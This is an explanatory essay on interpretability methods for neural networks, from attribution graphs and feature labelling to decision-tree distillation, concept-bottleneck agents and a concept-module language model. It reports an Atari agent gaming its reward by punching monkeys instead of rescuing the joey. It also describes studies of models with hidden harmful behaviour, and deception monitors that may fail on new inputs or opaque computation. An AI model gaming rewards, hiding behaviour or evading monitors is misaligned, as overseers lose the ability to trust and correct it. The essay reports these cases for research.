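In the circuit Amodei describes, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps produce "Austin". If the Texas feature has an activation of 2 and its connection to the feature for saying "Austin" has a strength of 0.4, it contributes 0.8 to that feature's input. If this description of the circuit is accurate, replacing the Texas feature with one for California should change the answer to "Sacramento".

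Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried. Even a successful graph leaves out much of the computation, so this figure doesn't mean that researchers understand a quarter of the model. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, the graphs also don't explain why the model attended to the tokens it did.

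Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can behave alike while using different internal procedures, so a replacement can also give the right output without working the way the original does. Researchers who find no sign of deception in the replacement therefore can't conclude that there is none in the original. They can test the steps in the graph by changing the original model, but this can't reveal a step that the replacement missed.

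Many language models now use mixture-of-experts layers, which make them harder to explain. In each of these layers, a router sends each activation to a few of many small networks, called experts. Some models have 8 experts per layer and others have 256 or more. If researchers patch an activation in one layer, later routers may choose different experts, making it hard to separate the direct effect of the patch from the effect of the new route. The number of possible routes also makes circuits harder to find.

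### Letting AI do the interpreting

People can't label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models to help. One model reads passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes a label, such as "names of rivers". Another model can then check the label by using it alone to predict how active the feature will be in new passages. If the predictions match the recorded activations, the label is probably useful.

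This can let labelling keep pace with much larger models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel estimate that testing their 835 networks with human participants would have cost over a billion dollars. But they also note that other researchers have questioned whether explanations written by language models are correct. A label can sound reasonable but miss much of what a feature does, and a weak test may not catch the mistake. Zimmermann and colleagues' own scoring program avoids written explanations, but it measures only how predictable a unit is, not what the unit responds to.

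Labels are also only the first step. An AI system that explains circuits would need to propose a mechanism, choose experiments that could disprove it, and report the cases where it fails. People could check a sample of its work, though they might miss rare mistakes.

### Do researchers need a full explanation?

After simple methods beat more complex ones, a Google DeepMind team turned away from full reverse-engineering, doubting whether it was the best use of researchers' time. By measuring progress on practical tasks, the team can discover sooner when a method isn't useful.

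Barez and colleagues also support this approach, arguing that demanding complete understanding before releasing a model may be impractical and would delay its benefits. They think partial understanding combined with good safeguards may be enough for most services, except where the stakes are high. They also cite experiments on models with deliberately hidden harmful behaviour. Ordinary tests can miss such behaviour, but researchers detected it by decoding the models' activations, without a full account of the mechanism.

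The case for more ambitious work is that researchers may not know what to look for. A monitor trained on one kind of deception could miss another. Barez and colleagues warn that monitoring and steering often become less reliable when the inputs change, and suggest that capable models might learn to compute in ways that are hard to inspect. A detailed account of the mechanism could reveal problems that a narrow monitor misses, but only if it covers the relevant part of the model.

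Barez and colleagues are fairly pessimistic about whether the tools are keeping pace. They write that as models grow, the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it "risks widening". Probes take little enough computing power to use on large models but give only a coarse picture, while methods that trace circuits in detail can require too much for the most advanced models. This supports Yosinski's forecast, but it is mainly a judgement about the computing demands and coverage of today's methods, and they don't measure the gap at different model sizes.

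## Can agents be built to be understandable from the start?

Researchers wouldn't need to reverse-engineer an agent if they built it from parts that people can read, such as a list of rules. Engineers seldom do this for hard tasks, partly because many believe a readable model will perform worse.

### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman described "two cultures" in his field. One starts from a simple model of how the data arose, and the other uses whatever algorithm predicts best. Breiman favoured the second, and argued that accurate prediction generally requires methods too complex to interpret. DARPA, the US defence research agency, later illustrated a similar idea with a chart. According to Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, the chart has deep networks at one end, as the most accurate and least interpretable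 method, and decision trees at the other. Decision trees reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions.

The article also gives an example where the most accurate model was not the safest. A team in Pittsburgh wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would develop severe complications, so that the others could go home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Decision trees did worse, but doctors could read their rules, and one rule was to send patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the hospital had always put these patients in intensive care, where they did so well that they looked low-risk in its records. The researchers were sure the networks had learned the same pattern. The networks' accuracy on old records therefore overstated how well they would have worked in practice.

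Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds rule-based models, denies that the trade-off always holds. Breiman had pointed out that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin argues that a simple one is probably among them. In 2022, she and two colleagues showed that a small decision tree can always solve a certain kind of maze optimally. But each question in these trees tests a weighted sum of several inputs, and Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that using a tree doesn't by itself make a policy interpretable.

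The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that neuroscientists who model the brain with deep networks gain accuracy but lose understanding. Crook and Kästner reply in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman* that understanding a model is different from understanding its subject. They accept that a more accurate model may be harder to understand, but think scientists can still use it to learn about the brain. Go players have similarly improved their openings by copying programs whose networks nobody can explain.

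That reply doesn't help much if someone has to trust an agent, because they need to understand the agent itself. But Crook and Kästner also give two separate reasons why networks are opaque. Training doesn't supply an explanation, and any explanation researchers found might be too complicated to grasp. Building an agent from readable rules solves the first problem but not necessarily the second.

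### Copying a network into a decision tree

It is hard to train a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried one such method on cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It scored only 104.3 out of 200 after 200,000 practice runs. Their own method, VIPER, trains an ordinary network first and then copies it:

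1. Train a network by reinforcement learning, and use it to estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s.
2. Let the network play some games, and record each situation with the action the network chose.
3. Draw a training set from the records, favouring situations in which a mistake would be costly.
4. Fit a decision tree to this set with a standard algorithm (one that Breiman helped to invent).
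5. Let the tree play. Add the situations it gets into to the records, each with the action the network would have chosen.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times and keep the tree that performs best.

Step 5 is necessary because the tree makes mistakes that the network doesn't, so it has to learn how to recover from situations the network never gets into. In step 3, the weight of each situation is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

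where V(s) is the value of continuing as the network would, and the last term is the value of the worst action. Suppose the ball in Pong is far away and the three actions are worth 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78. The weight is 0.02. If the ball is about to pass the paddle and the actions are worth 0.80, 0.10 and −0.20, the weight is 1, so VIPER is 50 times as likely to pick that situation for training.

In Pong, the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the agent's own paddle, not pixels. VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and answers) that scored a perfect 21, matching the network. Without the weighting, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. A tree with only 127 nodes scored 20, so the 769-node tree used about six times as many nodes to gain one more point. This looks like the long tail of rules that Lillicrap and Kording expected.

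On a version of cart-pole, a decision tree with one question and two answers got a perfect score. For HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. VIPER builds on earlier evidence that deep networks perform better mainly because they are easier to train, not because other models can't represent equally good solutions. If so, the trade-off between performance and understandability is partly due to limits in training methods, which researchers might overcome.

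Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could check. In a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, their 31-node decision tree got a perfect score in 50 test games. Software that searches for counterexamples then found that the paddle could move back and forth and miss a ball that started near the edge of the screen. After they added a question at the top of the tree to handle this case, a second check proved that the tree never loses if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen. Test games alone can't provide this guarantee, and obtaining it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole tree.

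The original network had not failed in that case, so the copying introduced the fault. An explanation of the tree may therefore be wrong about the network.

### How much performance is lost?

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copied networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves, the nodes that give an answer. The table shows seven of their ten tasks.

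| Task | Network's score | Tree's score |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 500 | 488 |
| Swinging up a two-part pendulum | −84 | −86 |
| Driving a weak car out of a valley | −101 | −102 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Swimming | 355 | 355 |
| Running (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees nearly matched the networks on the simpler tasks and beat the network at landing, possibly because the network had learned behaviour that didn't generalise. On running and walking, the trees scored about half as much as the networks. Ringer and Tokic think this is probably due to the limit on leaves. Bastani and colleagues' tree came much closer to its network on HalfCheetah, but it had almost five times as many nodes as Ringer and Tokic's tree and was copying a network that scored less than half as much as theirs.

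Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees by removing nodes that the agent rarely used, unless this lowered the reward too much. They reduced one cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. In a version of the landing task with finer control, the tree earned 90% of the network's reward with 1,024 leaves, 62% with 126 and 78% with 32, so the scores vary a lot. Small trees can also be enough for some practical tasks. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025), trees with at most 31 questions came close to the network's reward.

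Better methods might produce smaller trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible balance of size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree made to copy a network performs poorly when it can't fit the network well. A different policy might suit a tree better, but finding the best small tree directly is notoriously hard. *SPOT* (2025) notes that Rudin ranks this kind of problem as the top challenge in interpretable machine learning.

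### Readable line by line, but not as a whole

A person can work out any decision made by an evenly balanced decision tree with 1,024 leaves by answering ten questions, but understanding the whole policy means reading 1,024 rules. Kohler and colleagues measured these two kinds of difficulty separately. They copied networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees and very small networks, and wrote each one as a program that spelled out every calculation. They estimated the difficulty of following one decision from the time the program took to choose an action, and the difficulty of reading the whole policy from the program's length in bytes.

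Trees were easier than networks by the first measure, but a small network could be easier by the second measure than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Neither measure shows whether people understand the policy, and neither does Ringer and Tokic's count of leaves, which they acknowledge they still need to test with people.

A tree also doesn't show what an action is for. VIPER uses the network's estimates of future reward to choose the tree's training examples, but the finished tree contains only conditions and actions. A reader of the 769-node Pong tree could find the exact rule behind a move without learning whether the move helped set up a winning shot.

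### Policies written as short programs

A formula can sometimes replace a large number of yes-or-no questions. Kohler and colleagues print a program for the car in the valley, which has to rock back and forth to build up speed. From the car's position p and velocity v, the program calculates a score for each action and chooses the highest:

left = 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
no push = −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
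right = −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

School algebra is enough to work out how the nine numbers control the car. Subtracting the first line from the third shows that "right" beats "left" whenever v is greater than about 0.044p + 0.013. Near the bottom of the valley, where p is −0.5, that threshold is about −0.009. The car therefore mostly pushes in the direction it is already rolling, and it stops pushing when it is moving right very fast.

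Other researchers search for such formulas automatically. In genetic programming, a computer repeatedly alters and recombines candidate formulas and keeps the better ones. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes one project in which this method produced policies that performed at least as well as the alternatives and were less complex. But Bastani and colleagues note that programs from an early attempt to imitate networks did worse than networks even on cart-pole. The search is also hard because the number of possible programs grows very quickly with their length.

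Kohler and colleagues found that no type of policy was best for every task. The best balance of simplicity and reward came from a small network for landing a spacecraft and from a tree for Pong. Fairly simple policies could solve Pong and HalfCheetah, which are described by 20 and 17 numbers, but not Seaquest, a submarine game described by 180. Across all the tasks, the number of inputs was by far the best predictor of how long a good policy took to choose an action.

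This is some evidence that more complex tasks need policies that are harder to follow. But the trees had at most 256 leaves, and only about 400 of the 40,000 policies played Atari games, so the failure on Seaquest doesn't rule out a readable policy.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A tree is only as readable as its inputs, and few people could make sense of one that asked about the brightness of individual pixels. A concept bottleneck makes a model base its decisions on quantities that have names. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* introduces agents called SCoBots, which do this in three stages:

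1. An extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn these properties into relations, such as an object's speed or the distance between two objects.
3. A network with two layers of 64 units learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER copies it into a tree.

People can guide a SCoBot by deleting concepts they consider irrelevant or by adding rewards based on the concepts. The researchers compared guided SCoBots with ordinary networks on nine Atari games. These are five of them:

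| Game | Guided SCoBot | Ordinary network | Ordinary network, older version of the game | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 69.0 | 90.3 | 99.5 | 4.3 |
| Asterix | 5,043 | 2,127 | 10,433 | 8,503 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 790 | 13,297 | 3,035 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 837 | 1,262 | 20,182 |

The researchers conclude that SCoBots perform about as well as deep networks. This is mostly true on the newer versions of the games, which randomly repeat the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, but the deep network did far better on the older versions of Asterix and Kangaroo. The SCoBots also received extra rewards in some games. Their score of 2,411 on Seaquest is above the 2,000 that Kohler and colleagues count as solving the game, so Kohler's trees may have failed partly because they had no ready-made relations to work with.

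Points aren't always a good measure of success. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to climb to her captive joey, but an agent earns more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. After the researchers added a reward for getting closer to the joey, guided SCoBots completed the level, but the ordinary networks didn't.

The Pong tree showed that the agent relied on the opponent's position, which saliency maps had not made clear. In the example the researchers examined, the tree selected a move by comparing the heights of the two paddles and made little use of the ball's position. The researchers deleted the opponent from the list of concepts and trained a new agent, which could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Hilton and colleagues had left open whether researchers could improve an agent by editing its features. Here a readable design helped researchers correct an agent,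 although they had to retrain it.

However, the researchers read the objects from the console's memory, which avoided the hard problem of recognising them. When they simulated missed objects and inaccurate positions, a version that kept the network in the last stage still learned well in every game except Kangaroo. Someone also has to supply the right concepts. For example, the SCoBots' relations don't include a description of a maze, which an agent would need to play Ms. Pac-Man. Without the relations, the tree-based agents did worse in six of the nine games, because a tree, unlike a network, can't calculate distances itself.

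Even a well-chosen concept can carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose a network's value for "enemy nearby" is 0.90 when an enemy is close and 0.95 when that enemy is also about to fire. A later stage could use the difference to decide when to dodge, and someone reading only the name would miss it. SCoBots avoid this for distances and speeds by calculating them with fixed formulas. Leakage is still possible for concepts like sarcasm, which a language model has to learn because nobody can write a formula for them.

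### A language model with a concept module

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, published in August 2026 by the company Guide Labs, applies the bottleneck idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Guide Labs first collected more than 33,000 concepts, ranging from broad subjects such as sport to details such as ranked-choice ballot counting, and used software to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. It then added a module just before the model's output, so that the score for each possible token y is an exact sum:

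score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c to the score of token y, and ρ(y) is the remainder. If the token "goal" scores 5.0, with 3.5 from sport, 0.7 from other concepts and 0.8 left over, removing sport lowers its score by exactly 3.5. A sparse autoencoder doesn't guarantee this, because researchers fit it to an already trained network. Guide Labs cites a 2026 study in which random autoencoders matched trained ones on some tests of decoding and editing.

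The module contains 4% of Steerling-8B's weights. Guide Labs trained two types of language model with and without it, over a thousandfold range of computing power, and reports that the module reduced performance slightly and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Because of this difference in training, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap the module caused.

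Studies of ordinary networks have found no consistent effect of size on interpretability, but Guide Labs reports that all four of its measures improved with more computing power. Its models predicted concepts more accurately, separated them better from other information, relied on them more to produce output, and represented them internally in ways that more closely matched the human labels. Results from smaller models closely predicted three of the four measures for Steerling-8B.

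Guide Labs defined these measures, built the concept library and trained the models, so researchers outside the company need to confirm the finding. The measures are also close to what the training rewarded. A model trained partly to predict concept labels will probably get better at predicting them with more computing power, just as it gets better at predicting text. The evidence would be stronger if people could use the concepts to predict a model's mistakes, and did so more accurately for larger models.

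Leakage, where a concept carries information its label doesn't mention, could also affect the results. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. The sum would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but the label would only partly explain that effect.

The design allows some decoding and control without reverse-engineering the model afterwards, but the layers before the module still form an ordinary network. The sum shows how, in the last step, the concept of sport makes "goal" more likely, but not how the earlier layers detected that the text was about sport. Guide Labs says it doesn't claim that the entire model is understandable.
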